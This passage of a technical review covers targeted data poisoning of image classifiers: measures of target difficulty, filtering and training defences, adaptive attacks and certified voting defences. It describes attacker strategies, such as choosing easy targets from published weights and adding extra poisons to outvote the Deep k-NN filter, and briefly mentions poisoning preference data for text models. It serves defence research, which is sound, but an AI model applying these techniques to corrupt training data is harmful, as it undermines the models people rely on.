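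$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta\,g)=y_p\},\qquad g=\nabla_w\,\ell\big((x_t,y_p);\,w_c\big)$$

To find $\delta$, the researchers double the step until the label flips, then repeatedly halve the interval until they know the threshold to within 0.0001. They average the result over eight clean networks. Computing $\delta$ for all nine poison classes on one network takes 1.3 seconds and needs no training data, so someone with only a published model's weights could do it. The value $\delta$ is a step size, and the distance the parameters move is $\delta\,\|g\|$. The search assumes that once the label has flipped, larger steps keep it flipped, which is not guaranteed in a deep network.

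The *budget lower bound* $\tau$ asks how many poisons it would take to hold the model at the parameters $w_p=w_c-\delta g$ that this step reaches. Training comes to rest only where the gradients of all training samples cancel out. At $w_p$ the clean images still pull the parameters away, and the poisons have to balance that pull. A theorem that three members of the team, Lu, Kamath and Yu, published in 2023 limits how much each poison can contribute, so the poison budget $b$ must satisfy

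$$b\ \ge\ \tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\ g(D_c)\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\ 0\right\}$$

where $g(D_c)$ is the average gradient of the clean data at $w_p$, $c$ is the number of classes and $W$ is Lambert's function, the inverse of $z e^z$. For ten classes the denominator is about 1.1. (Xu and colleagues print its argument as $c-1/e$, probably a slip for $(c-1)/e$, which is what the derivation gives for a linear classifier. The difference only rescales $\tau$ and leaves every ranking as it was.)

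Despite its name, $\tau$ applies to only one particular set of parameters. Many other sets would also mislabel the target, some perhaps with a smaller budget, so $\tau$ is not the minimum needed to poison it. The study's averages for $\tau$ run from 0.04 to 0.34 per cent, all below the usual budget of 1 per cent, so the bound would not have ruled out the typical attack in any class and can serve only as a ranking.

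Both measures rank poison classes moderately well. For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the poison classes with the lowest and highest success rates. $\delta$ was larger for the harder poison class in eight of the ten true classes, all but cats and horses. $\tau$ also ranked the pair correctly in eight, all but dogs and horses. Random guessing would get at least eight right about once in 18 attempts. The ranges overlap heavily, so a comparison that holds for ships on average may fail for a particular ship.

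Two further results favour $\delta$. When the researchers compared two poison classes for the same target, the average difference in $\delta$ grew with the difference in attack success. Among images with similar EPAs, sorting by $\delta$ or $\tau$ separated easy from hard targets much better than sorting by EPA.

### Evidence from other work

Several older studies also found that vulnerability varies from target to target, although they predate EPA and so cannot confirm the measure itself. *Datamodels* (2022), a study of how single predictions depend on the training data, found that for half of CIFAR-10's test images, changing the labels of 35 well-chosen training images (0.07 per cent of the training set) was enough to flip the prediction. A clean-label attacker may not change labels, but the result is consistent with the finding that many images need very few poisons while others need more.

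*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) compares targets in more detail. The attacker wants a model to misclassify at least half of a chosen group, such as female clerical workers in census data. Rose, Suya and Evans measure a group's difficulty by the smallest number of added poisons that achieves this in their experiments, as a share of the clean data. Unlike a success rate, this measure still distinguishes between targets when a fixed-budget attack would succeed on all of them.

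Rose and colleagues attacked linear classifiers, targeting thousands of groups. They first discarded every group for which the clean model already met the attacker's goal, which removed 9,591 of 21,908 groups in artificial datasets and 1,602 of 4,338 in the census data. When the classes overlapped, nearly all groups were easy to poison. When the classes were well separated, difficulty varied widely, and in one dataset the amount of poison needed ranged from about 5 to about 36 per cent of the training data. Two census groups of women in clerical jobs were similar in size and differed only in their recorded relationship status, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Attacking one group took poisons equal to 7 per cent of the data, while attacking the other took 2 per cent.

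The useful predictor of a group's difficulty was how much the loss on all the clean data has to rise before a model misclassifies the group. The clean model's accuracy on the group, its loss on the group and the group's size did not predict difficulty. Few poisons are enough if the boundary can move across the group without disturbing other data, but clean data surrounding the group make that move harder. This measure is close to $\tau$, which also measures the pull of the clean data at the parameters the attacker wants, and it offers some independent support for looking beyond the target itself. The results support EPA less directly. Clean accuracy did not predict difficulty, which fits the finding that a finished model's confidence is uninformative, but a linear classifier of this kind has no comparable epoch-by-epoch learning history to examine. Rose and colleagues caution that their results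 may not extend to more complex models.

Theory gives some support to the hypothesis behind EPA. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the best possible learner needs $n$ clean samples to label a particular test sample correctly, no defence with $N$ training samples can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisons for that test sample. The intuition is that if one training sample in $n$ is poisoned, $n$ samples drawn for learning will contain about one poison. With 50,000 training images, the conjectured limit is about 500 poisons for an image that takes 100 samples to learn and about 50 for one that takes 1,000, up to a constant factor.

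Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few simplified problems. They state it for each test sample separately because they expect difficulty to vary. In handwritten digits, a 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8. An image that networks keep getting wrong during training probably takes more samples to learn, so fewer poisons should be enough to get it misclassified, as Xu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. However, the conjecture assumes an attacker who can insert and remove any samples, and it sets an upper limit on what defences can achieve. It doesn't predict how often gradient matching will succeed.

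### Which targets a paper should report

Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators rank the test set by EPA and report the success rate on the hardest few per cent of targets, "rather than averaging over random samples". They call this the worst case, meaning the worst case for the attacker. In security research the phrase usually means the worst case for the defender, which here is the easiest target.

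Which success rate matters depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. The airport smuggler who must get one particular bag past the scanner can't choose how difficult it is, and the hard-target rate shows how badly the attack might do. A smuggler who has 20 bags and needs to get only one through can train clean networks on similar images, compute the EPA and $\delta$ of each bag, and poison the training data to target the easiest.

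| Targets tested | Question the rate answers | Gradient matching on airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Not selected for difficulty | How often does the attack work on an arbitrary target? | 78.94% |
| Highest EPA | How well does it work on targets that resist it? | 47.28% |
| Lowest EPA | How well does it work if the attacker chooses an easy target? | 93.83% |

To make the last rate describe a real attacker, the test should include only targets that clean models label correctly, because she has no reason to poison a model that already makes the error she wants. Some of the remaining targets are still easy. Bullseye polytope's 94.7 per cent in transfer learning comes from such targets, as does the 90.5 per cent for airplanes that the clean model had classified with near certainty. These are probably the study's most worrying results for a defender, who could not tell from the finished clean model's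 answers that the images were vulnerable.

Reporting only the hardest targets makes sense in a paper that proposes an attack, because it avoids overstating the attack's strength. In a paper that proposes a defence, it would exaggerate how well the defence works. With no defence in place, feature collision succeeded on only 1.2 per cent of high-EPA targets in transfer learning, so any defence tested against it on those targets would look nearly perfect.

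*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) makes a similar argument about defences against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Its example is an invented "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. Measured over the whole dataset, this defence looks almost perfectly private, and adding more records that it protects makes it look better still, but it gives that one person no privacy. In the same way, adding hard targets to a poisoning test lowers the attack's average success rate. Aerni and colleagues therefore test defences on the most vulnerable samples, with attacks adapted to each defence. In five case studies, they found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by a factor of about ten.

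Xu and colleagues advise defenders to find the images with the *lowest* EPA and protect those first, by inspecting them manually, checking whether several models disagree about them, or using a certified defence. This is sensible but can be hard to do, because EPA requires training on clean data, and a defender who suspects poisoning may have no dataset that she knows to be clean. She also needs to have the image before the attacker uses it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use the same scores to find easy targets, but argue that attackers could already do this by trying many attacks, so the scores only reduce the work involved.

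Since EPA ranks single images poorly, the 50 airplanes with the highest EPA are not necessarily the 50 hardest to poison. A tester who wants the easiest and hardest targets could attack every target and sort them by the results, but with eight victims per target, some would rank at the top or bottom by luck. To correct for this, the tester would have to sort the targets using one set of poisons and victims, then measure the success rate with new ones. Publishing the result for every target would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

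## Filtering and training defences: results that depend on the attack used

The measured strength of a defence depends on the attack used to test it. The *Deep k-NN* filter deletes suspicious images from the training set before training. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, reported that it caught 799 of 800 feature collision poisons on CIFAR-10. In the 2026 tests in *SAGE*, the same filter caught an average of 34 out of 500 poisons. Those poisons were much harder to find, but they also rarely worked.

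### How Deep k-NN finds a poison

Feature collision and convex polytope both place poisons close to the target in the network's feature space. If the target is a frog and the poison class is "ship", the poisons carry the label "ship" but have features that lie among those of frogs. The filter uses this mismatch:

1. Pass every training image through a trained network and record its features.
2. For each image, find the $k$ other images with the closest features.
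3. Count the labels of those $k$ neighbours.
4. Delete the image unless its own label is the most common one or ties for first place.

The choice of $k$ matters because a poison's nearest neighbours can include other poisons with the same label. Suppose five poisoned ships surround one frog, and every other image nearby is a clean frog. In the worst case for the defender, a poison's four nearest neighbours are the other four poisons. With $k=4$ the vote is 4 to 0 for "ship", and with $k=8$ it is tied 4 to 4, so the poison stays in both cases. With $k=9$ the vote is 5 to 4 for "frog", and the filter deletes the poison. In general, $n$ poisons grouped this way can survive the filter until $k$ exceeds $2(n-1)$. Peri and colleagues give the slightly safer rule $k>2n$.

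A defender doesn't know $n$, so she will want a large $k$, but a very large $k$ deletes clean images. In a fine-tuning set with 50 images per class, a clean ship image can have at most 49 other ships among its neighbours. If $k$ is 200 and all 50 airplanes are also among them, the airplanes outvote the ships and the filter deletes the clean image. Peri and colleagues found that test accuracy dropped slightly once $k$ passed twice the class size, and sharply once it passed four times. They recommend a $k$ between one and two times the class size.

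### The original results, and the choice of poisons

Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 poisons for feature collision and set $k$ to 5,000, the number of images per class. The filter deleted all but one of the poisons and 0.6 per cent of the clean images, or about 300. For convex polytope, they made 102 sets of five poisons, tested them on eight architectures and set $k$ to 50. The filter deleted all 510 poisons and 4.3 per cent of the clean images, or about 21 out of 500. After filtering, both attacks failed every time, and the victims' accuracy on other images was about the same as without the filter.

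These tests included only poisons that had already fooled an undefended victim. The undefended success rate was therefore 100 per cent, although convex polytope had originally succeeded only about half the time. This selection stops a defence from getting credit for poisons that had already failed without it, but the defence can still get credit when poisons that worked once fail by chance on a new victim. Suppose every set of poisons has a 45 per cent chance of working each time a victim trains. If a tester keeps the sets that worked once and trains new victims on them, 55 per cent of the attacks will fail even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would score 55 per cent. It would score zero if the same sets always worked and the others never did. Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between.

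The same study included a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. This removed only 47 of the 510 convex polytope poisons, yet the attack then failed 33.2 per cent of the time. A standard outlier detector, the one-class SVM, removed 114 poisons, and the attack failed 29.9 per cent of the time. Removing more than twice as many poisons didn't help, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second try anyway. But with Deep k-NN the attack failed 100 per cent of the time, far more than in either comparison, so the filter clearly worked on these poisons.

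Testing a defence only on poisons that succeed without it also leaves out attacks that succeed only when the defence is used. This can happen if a filter deletes the clean frog images that kept the target correctly classified. In *SAGE*, bullseye polytope succeeded in 30 per cent of trials on TinyImageNet without a defence and in 50 per cent after a filter called Meta-Sift. With 20 trials each, the difference could be chance, but a test limited to successful poisons could not have detected any increase.

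### Bullseye polytope against the same filter

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the Deep k-NN filter against two attacks, convex polytope and bullseye polytope, the second of which places the target at the centre of the poisons. They used 50 targets and eight victim models, included unsuccessful attacks in the results, and assumed that the attacker didn't know about the filter. The victim trained only the model's final layer, on 500 images. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column shows how many clean images the filter deleted when the attacker used five bullseye polytope poisons.

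| $k$ | Bullseye, 5 poisons | Convex, 5 poisons | Bullseye, 10 poisons | Convex, 10 poisons | Clean images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5 | 37.25 | 57.75 | 51.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 6.75 | 49.25 | 14 | 33 |
| 4 | 14.75 | 2.5 | 46.75 | 12.5 | 22 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0 | 31.25 | 3.25 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 26.5 | 2.25 | 21 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 22 |

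Against ten poisons with $k=8$, bullseye polytope still succeeded 31.25 per cent of the time, but a tester who used only convex polytope would conclude that this setting is nearly enough. Bullseye polytope's poisons more often had another ship as their nearest neighbour, so the filter removed fewer of them when $k$ was small. The attack stopped working almost exactly where the voting example predicts, just above $k=8$ for five poisons and $k=18$ for ten.

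The filter deleted about 21 clean images at every $k$ from 4 to 22, so raising $k$ within that range removed no more clean data. There was a trade-off when the target belonged to none of the training classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with pictures of flowers as targets and "ship" again as the poison class. With no flower images near the poisons to outvote them, the attack still succeeded 66 per cent of the time at $k=50$. Stopping it completely required a $k$ above 150, at which point the filter deleted more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

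The filter also fails if the poisons outnumber the images in the target's class. Peri and colleagues had studied a related problem, in which the target's class was smaller than the others. They found that the filter became less reliable once that class had less than about 70 per cent as many images as the others. Copying that class's images until the classes were equal in size restored nearly perfect protection.

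A simpler filter deletes the images in each class that lie farthest from the class's average features, its *centroid*. Against five bullseye polytope poisons, deleting the farthest 10 per cent of each class cut the attack's success rate from 42.5 to 0.25 per cent. This removed 50 images, about twice as many as Deep k-NN needed to delete. Against ten poisons, the attack still succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time at the same setting, and nearly complete protection required deleting a fifth of the data. With 25 poisons, half of the ship class, deleting 40 per cent of the data lowered the success rate only from 75 to 70 per cent. When poisons make up this much of a class, they can pull the centroid towards themselves, and each deleted clean image gives the remaining poisons more influence.

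### Poisons that stay among their own class

Both filters rely on poisons having unusual features for their label. Gradient matching doesn't need such features, because its poisons only have to push the network's parameters in the direction the attacker wants. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on six CIFAR-10 runs with 2,000 poisons each. When the filter deleted 500 images, an average of 248 were poisons, compared with 200 expected from random deletion. They call this close to guessing, but the test favoured the attacker. Judging by the expected numbers, the filter searched only the poison class, where 2,000 poisons made up 40 per cent of the images. Poisons that common are unlikely to look like outliers. They also don't report the attack success rate after filtering for this test.

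The same reasoning explains the two very different results for Deep k-NN on feature collision. Peri and colleagues blended the target into each poison and set no hard limit on pixel changes, so the poisons could get very close to the target. *SAGE* limited the perturbation radius to 8, 16 or 22. At a radius of 8, most poisons probably stayed among images of their own class, where the filter would not delete them. As the radius grew from 8 to 22, the average number of poisons caught rose from 34 to 115, and the attack's success rate without a defence rose from 15 to 35 per cent.

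### Defences that change the training

A victim can also train in a way that limits each image's influence, instead of deleting images. *Differentially private* training cuts large gradients to a fixed length and adds random noise. Geiping and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation because it cuts the gradient of a whole batch rather than of each image. Without this defence, gradient matching succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in their usual test of ten targets, and the victims' models were about 92 per cent accurate on other images. Using the defence to push the success rate below 15 per cent lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

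Adversarial training, a standard protection against evasion attacks, trains a network on images altered to fool it. Peri and colleagues gave the victim a feature extractor trained this way, and the convex polytope attack failed 98.6 per cent of the time with poisons that had worked before. Accuracy fell from 94 to about 85 per cent, whereas Deep k-NN had stopped the same attack with almost no loss of accuracy. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts the idea to poisoning. The defender creates poisons during training and adds them to the batches, so that the network becomes less sensitive to them.

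*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) proposes adding as much noise to the training images as possible without changing how the network classifies them, plus some random noise. This kind of defence removes no training images, so testers can't count the poisons it caught. They have to compare attack success rates and model accuracy with and without the defence.

EPIC, the method in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), combines the two approaches. It groups training images by their gradients and drops isolated images as training proceeds. The tests follow the rules of the 2021 benchmark, with a radius of 8. Against bullseye polytope on TinyImageNet, with the victim trained from scratch, EPIC reduced the success rate to zero, and accuracy was 57.5 per cent. The benchmark had recorded a 44 per cent success rate for this attack without a defence.

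*SAGE*, which also follows the benchmark, tested EPIC against the same attack on the same dataset. The attack's success rate was 30 per cent with and without EPIC, while EPIC lowered accuracy from 61.5 to 55.7 per cent. EPIC dropped 40 per cent of all the images but only 35 per cent of the poisons, so it was no better than random deletion at removing poisons. The two tests may have used different settings for EPIC, since the right amount to drop depends on the data.

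### Five defences on the same poisons

The defence proposed in *SAGE* starts from a few images that an expert has already checked. In the default setup on CIFAR-10, these are two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100 converts every image into features, and each unchecked image gets a score based on how similar it is to the 22 checked ones:

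$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between images $i$ and $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much more the closest images count. The defender deletes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

The researchers tested this method and four others against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, with 20 pairs of target and base image per setting. None of the attackers knew about the defences. The table shows the results for gradient matching with a radius of 16, 500 poisons and victims trained from scratch.

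| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Images deleted | Poisons among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |
| Confusion Training | 15% | 90.5% | not stated | not stated |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 89.5% | 1,000 | 51 |

(Meta-Sift ranks images by how clean they appear. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images to the training data, so that the network can fit little except the poisons.)

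SAGE and EPIC have the same success rate, but EPIC deleted 40 per cent of the training set to reach it. Only 12 per cent of the poisons were among the deleted data, so the share of poisons in the remaining data rose. The title *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* suggests a possible explanation. If a few poisons cause most of the attack's effect, removing those few could be enough.

A more serious reason for doubt is that accuracy fell by four to seven points under every defence. Deep k-NN deleted only 225 of 50,000 images, which shouldn't lower accuracy by nearly five points. The defended victims may therefore have trained differently from the undefended ones, and that difference may explain part of the fall in attack success. When Geiping and colleagues deleted a random half of a poisoned ImageNet, including about half of the poisons, the attack still succeeded in all five runs. Losing 39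 poisons out of 500 would hardly explain a drop in attack success from 95 to 10 per cent, unless those 39 were unusually important. Training victims on data with 225 random images removed would settle the question. The result for SAGE is easier to believe, because SAGE removed nearly all the poisons.

SAGE kept the success rate of all three attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5 per cent or lower and deleted at most 2 per cent of the data. On TinyImageNet, it found only about half of the poisons but still cut bullseye polytope's success rate from 30 to 10 per cent, with no loss of accuracy.

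SAGE has an advantage over the other methods because it starts with confirmed poisons. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, an inspector would have to look at about 200 images to encounter two. *SAGE* cites an earlier finding that professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of poisons like these. At that rate, they would have to inspect about 1,400 images to identify two, while also avoiding mistaking clean images for poisons. The method therefore suits a victim who already has good evidence of an attack, such as poisons recovered in a forensic investigation.

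### Why the undefended rate matters

Suppose one defence lowers an attack's success rate from 45 to 5 per cent, and another lowers a different attack's rate from 5 to 1 per cent, with each rate measured over 100 trials. The second defence has the lower final rate, but it prevented only four successes, compared with 40 for the first. Its effect could also be due to chance, because the drop from 5 successes to 1 is less than two standard errors, while the drop from 45 to 5 is more than seven standard errors.

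The two defences can't be ranked by the share of successes they removed, which was 89 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second. Even without an attack, a network with 95 per cent accuracy would give the target a randomly chosen wrong label about 0.6 per cent of the time. After subtracting this baseline from every rate, we find that both defences removed about 90 per cent of the attack's effect. The second could not have done much better, because its attack had so little effect to remove, and these figures don't show how it would have handled the stronger attack.

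*SAGE* reports that, at a radius of 8, its defence reduced the success rates of both feature collision and bullseye polytope to zero. Without the defence, feature collision had succeeded in three of 20 attempts and bullseye polytope in all 20. Even the bullseye polytope result leaves some doubt, because an attack with a true success rate of 14 per cent would still fail in all 20 attempts about 5 per cent of the time.

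A low attack success rate also means little if the defence makes the model much less accurate. In a separate test on backdoors, a defence called FLARE cut the success rates of three attacks from about 90 per cent or more to around 10 per cent or less. But it also reduced the models' accuracy on clean images from about 95 per cent to between 46 and 55 per cent.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

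An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Random crops and flips, which victims don't usually use as a defence, greatly weakened gradient matching until the attacker applied them to her own poisons too. Testing them as a defence against only a non-adaptive attack would have shown a large benefit, most of which disappears against an adaptive one.

Of the tests described here, only the one on gradient noise included an adaptive attacker. Geiping and colleagues let the attacker know how much noise the victim would add. The attacker then added fresh noise of the same strength each time when measuring how well the poisons' gradient matched the target's. Geiping and colleagues describe this simple change as a good baseline counter-attack, so even noise that greatly reduces accuracy protects less against an attacker who knows the noise level.

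Aghakhani and colleagues point out that deep k-NN can be beaten too, if an attacker adds enough extra poisons close to the existing ones to win the vote. Going from five to ten poisons raised bullseye polytope's success rate at $k=10$ from zero to 26.5 per cent. A defender can respond by raising $k$, which forces the attacker to outnumber the target's whole class. In the 500-image set that would take more than 50 poisons instead of five, so the filter is still useful. Peri and colleagues present it as a simple baseline that should prompt more sophisticated attacks.

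*SAGE* discusses adaptive attacks but doesn't run any. It argues that the attacker has neither the feature extractor's weights nor the list of checked images, so she can't calculate her poisons' scores. This is only partly reassuring, because she could train a similar extractor on CIFAR-100, which took the researchers about half an hour, and use it as a substitute. The paper also concedes that she could make her poisons less similar to one another without knowing the extractor or the checked images. This would probably make the poisons less effective, but how much less is unknown.

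Adaptive attacks take more work and have no standard form. The five defences in the comparison could share the same 20 sets of poisons in each setting, but adaptive attacks would need a new set for each defence. Because each attack would be different, the success rates would be hard to compare, and a failed attack might only mean that the tester had designed it badly. These are good reasons to report the standard attacks as well, but they don't justify leaving out simple adaptive ones, such as adding the victim's own noise or using more poisons. No number of failed attacks can rule out a better one, so some researchers look for defences with provable guarantees instead.

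## Certified defences: guarantees per test sample without running an attack

A *certified defence* replaces the test attack with a proof. For each test sample, the defender computes a *certificate*, which is a number of changes to the training data up to which no attacker can alter the prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method that most later work builds on. Its median certificate on CIFAR-10 is nine changes, whereas attacks tested on that dataset usually alter 500 images.

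### Why a vote limits the damage

In deep partition aggregation (DPA), the defender splits the training data into $k$ parts by a fixed rule. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder as the part number. The defender trains one model on each part, and the $k$ models vote on every test image. If two classes tie, the one with the lower index wins.

The rule that assigns images to parts may depend only on the image itself. If it depended on the image's position in the dataset, adding one image at the start would shift the position of every image after it, and a single poison could affect every model. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the images in each part and fix the random seed. A part that the attacker hasn't touched then always produces the same model.

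An inserted or deleted image therefore changes one part and at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. If $n_c$ models vote for the leading class $c$, the prediction survives any

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ has the lower index and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise.

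Suppose 50 models vote on a picture of a frog, with 31 votes for "frog", 13 for "ship" and 6 for "deer". Nine poisons can at worst bring the vote to 22–22, and "frog" wins the tie because it has a lower class number in CIFAR-10 than "ship" (6 versus 8). A tenth could make it 21–23, so the certificate is 9. If the 13 votes had gone to "cat" (class 3), "cat" would have won the tie and the certificate would be 8.

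An attacker who wants a particular wrong label may need more poisons than this. To get the label "deer", she has to change 13 votes, because changing 12 still leaves "frog" ahead by 19 to 18.

An altered image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new pixel values can move it to a different part. A certificate of 9 therefore covers nine added images but only four altered ones.

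The defender doesn't need clean data to use the guarantee. The number of changes between the clean and poisoned datasets is the same in both directions, so she can compute the certificate on the data she has. If the certificate is 9 and the attacker made at most 9 changes, the prediction is the same as it would have been with clean data. She still has to assume a limit on the number of changes the attacker made.

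### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

*Certified accuracy* at a given number of changes is the share of test images that the ensemble labels correctly with a certificate of at least that number. Raising the number of parts, $k$, allows larger certificates, up to a maximum of $k/2$, but leaves each model with less data. With 50 parts, each model trains on about 1,000 images and is 56 per cent accurate, while the vote is 70 per cent accurate. The vote's clean accuracy falls to 56 per cent with 250 parts and 45 per cent with 1,000. A ResNet-18 trained on all the data reaches about 95 per cent, although part of that gap arises because Levine and Feizi used a smaller network.

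Two later methods derive stronger guarantees from the vote. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the parts of the training data overlap. In one CIFAR-10 version, they cut the data into 1,600 pieces and train 1,600 models on 32 pieces each, so each model still gets a fiftieth of the data. One poisoned sample reaches 32 models, also a fiftieth of the total. But some of those 32 usually vote for another class already, so the sample can take less than a fiftieth of all votes from the leading class.

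*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. In the frog example, the six models that voted for "deer" now choose between "frog" and "ship". If four of them give "frog" the higher score, the second round ends 35 to 15, and the attacker has to change 11 votes there instead of 10. She could also try to keep "frog" out of the top two in the first round, or get a third class into the second, so the certificate is based on whichever route requires the least poisoning.

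The table shows certified accuracy in per cent. Each model is trained on about a fiftieth of the data. Boosted DPA trains 16 models on each part, using different random seeds, and averages their scores before the vote.

| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07 | 46.44 | 33.46 | 19.36 |
| Finite aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31 | 50.31 | 36.03 | 19.93 |
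| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80 | 49.09 | 36.04 | 21.30 |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.56 | 52.55 | 38.83 | 21.97 |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 800 | 61.87 | 52.71 | 41.51 | 27.47 |

Training noise explains little of these differences. When Rezaei and colleagues repeated the DPA tests 16 times, the standard deviation was about 0.2 points. The run-off requires no extra training, while finite aggregation multiplies the training time. With 250 parts, training took about 3 hours for DPA with a run-off and 47 hours for a version of finite aggregation with 4,000 models.

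Rezaei and colleagues also report 47.61 per cent at 20 changes for a boosted version with 32 seeds per part. That result looks doubtful because doubling the seeds from 16 to 32 added 20 points here but less than half a point on a traffic-sign dataset. Doubling them from 8 to 16 added nothing at 20 changes with 250 parts. The paper's claim to beat finite aggregation by up to 27 points depends on this one configuration. In the other CIFAR-10 tests, the largest gain is about eight points.

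*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) calls voting the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. The largest recent gain applies to a weaker attacker who can only flip labels. DPA's proof assumes that a single change is always enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead compute how many label flips each model can withstand, for networks so wide that their training has an exact mathematical description. With ten parts, they certified up to 26.5 per cent more flips in the median than the older proof did with 1,000 parts. This doesn't help against clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels unchanged.

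### What a certificate leaves open

The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, even if they know the defence in full, use wrong labels or insert images that look nothing like the class. A filter or training defence tested only against known attacks cannot provide such a guarantee.

The certificate is a lower bound, however, so a prediction without one may still be safe. At 20 changes, DPA with 50 parts fails to certify about 81 per cent of test images. This includes the roughly 30 per cent that it mislabels even without poison. It labels the remaining 51 per cent correctly, but the proof is too weak to certify them. To make the ensemble mislabel one of these images, an attacker would have to change the predictions of many models with roughly one poison each, among about 1,000 clean images per model, and the proof does not show that this is possible.

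An experiment on text models suggests how large this gap can be. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an existing attack that altered a tenth of the examples used to teach a model which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded 9 to 47 per cent of the time against a single model, depending on the subject and settings, but at most 3 per cent of the time against a vote among 20 models. A simple majority vote among 20 models can certify at most ten changes, presumably far fewer than the attacker made. However, the attack was designed for single models, so one designed to beat the vote might have done better.

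### Converting certified accuracy into a limit on attack success

DPA's 46 per cent certified accuracy and gradient matching's 45 per cent ASR in the 2021 benchmark are not comparable. The certified accuracy covers all 10,000 test images and an attacker limited to ten changes, while the ASR covers 100 sampled targets and a single attack that replaced 1 per cent of the training data. The victims also differ, since a certificate for a vote among 50 small networks does not apply to one ResNet-18.

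Certified accuracy does give an upper limit on the ASR of any attack against the same ensemble. An attack can succeed only on a target that is not certified as correct, so over targets drawn at random from the test set the expected ASR is at most 100 per cent minus the certified accuracy. Many attack tests use only targets that the clean model labels correctly. For those, the limit is

$$\text{ASR}\ \le\ 1-\frac{\text{certified accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

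The table applies both limits to DPA with 50 parts, which has a clean accuracy of 70.15 per cent.

| Changes | Altered images | Certified accuracy | Highest possible ASR, all targets | Highest possible ASR, targets correct without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 58.07% | 41.9% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 46.44% | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 19.36% | 80.6% | 72.4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

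The last row shows the budget used in most attack tests on CIFAR-10, where the limit is useless. Splitting the data into more parts would not fix this, because surviving 1,000 changes takes at least 2,000 models and a unanimous vote, and each model would then have only 25 training images. Splitting also doesn't reduce the proportion of poisons in an attack of this size. If 500 poisons are spread evenly over 50 parts, each model trains on ten poisons among 1,000 images, which is still 1 per cent.

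The limit also doesn't apply to targets that a tester picks because they are easy to attack. Those images may be the ones without a certificate, so the tester would have to compute certified accuracy for that group alone.

A fair comparison would run an attack on the ensemble itself, with the same targets and the same number of changes. The ASR would then measure the damage a known attack does, and the converted certificate would give an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. Both measures let the attacker use all her changes on one target at a time. If a single set of poisons must work against the entire test set, the guarantee improves slightly. Wang and colleagues found that with one change, DPA certifies 67.85 per cent of images when each is considered separately, but guarantees an accuracy of 68.79 per cent over the whole test set.

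### How learning theory scores a targeted attack

Learning theorists study the same problem without fixing a network or a dataset. They draw a training set $S$ of $n$ examples and a test point $x$ with label $y$ at random from the same source. The attacker sees all of it and replaces up to a share $b$ of the examples. The learner then trains on the result and has to label $x$. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, score a learner $L$ by its *adversarial risk*:

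$$\Pr_{S,\,(x,y)}\Big[\text{there is an } S' \text{ within the budget such that } L(S')(x)\neq y\Big]$$

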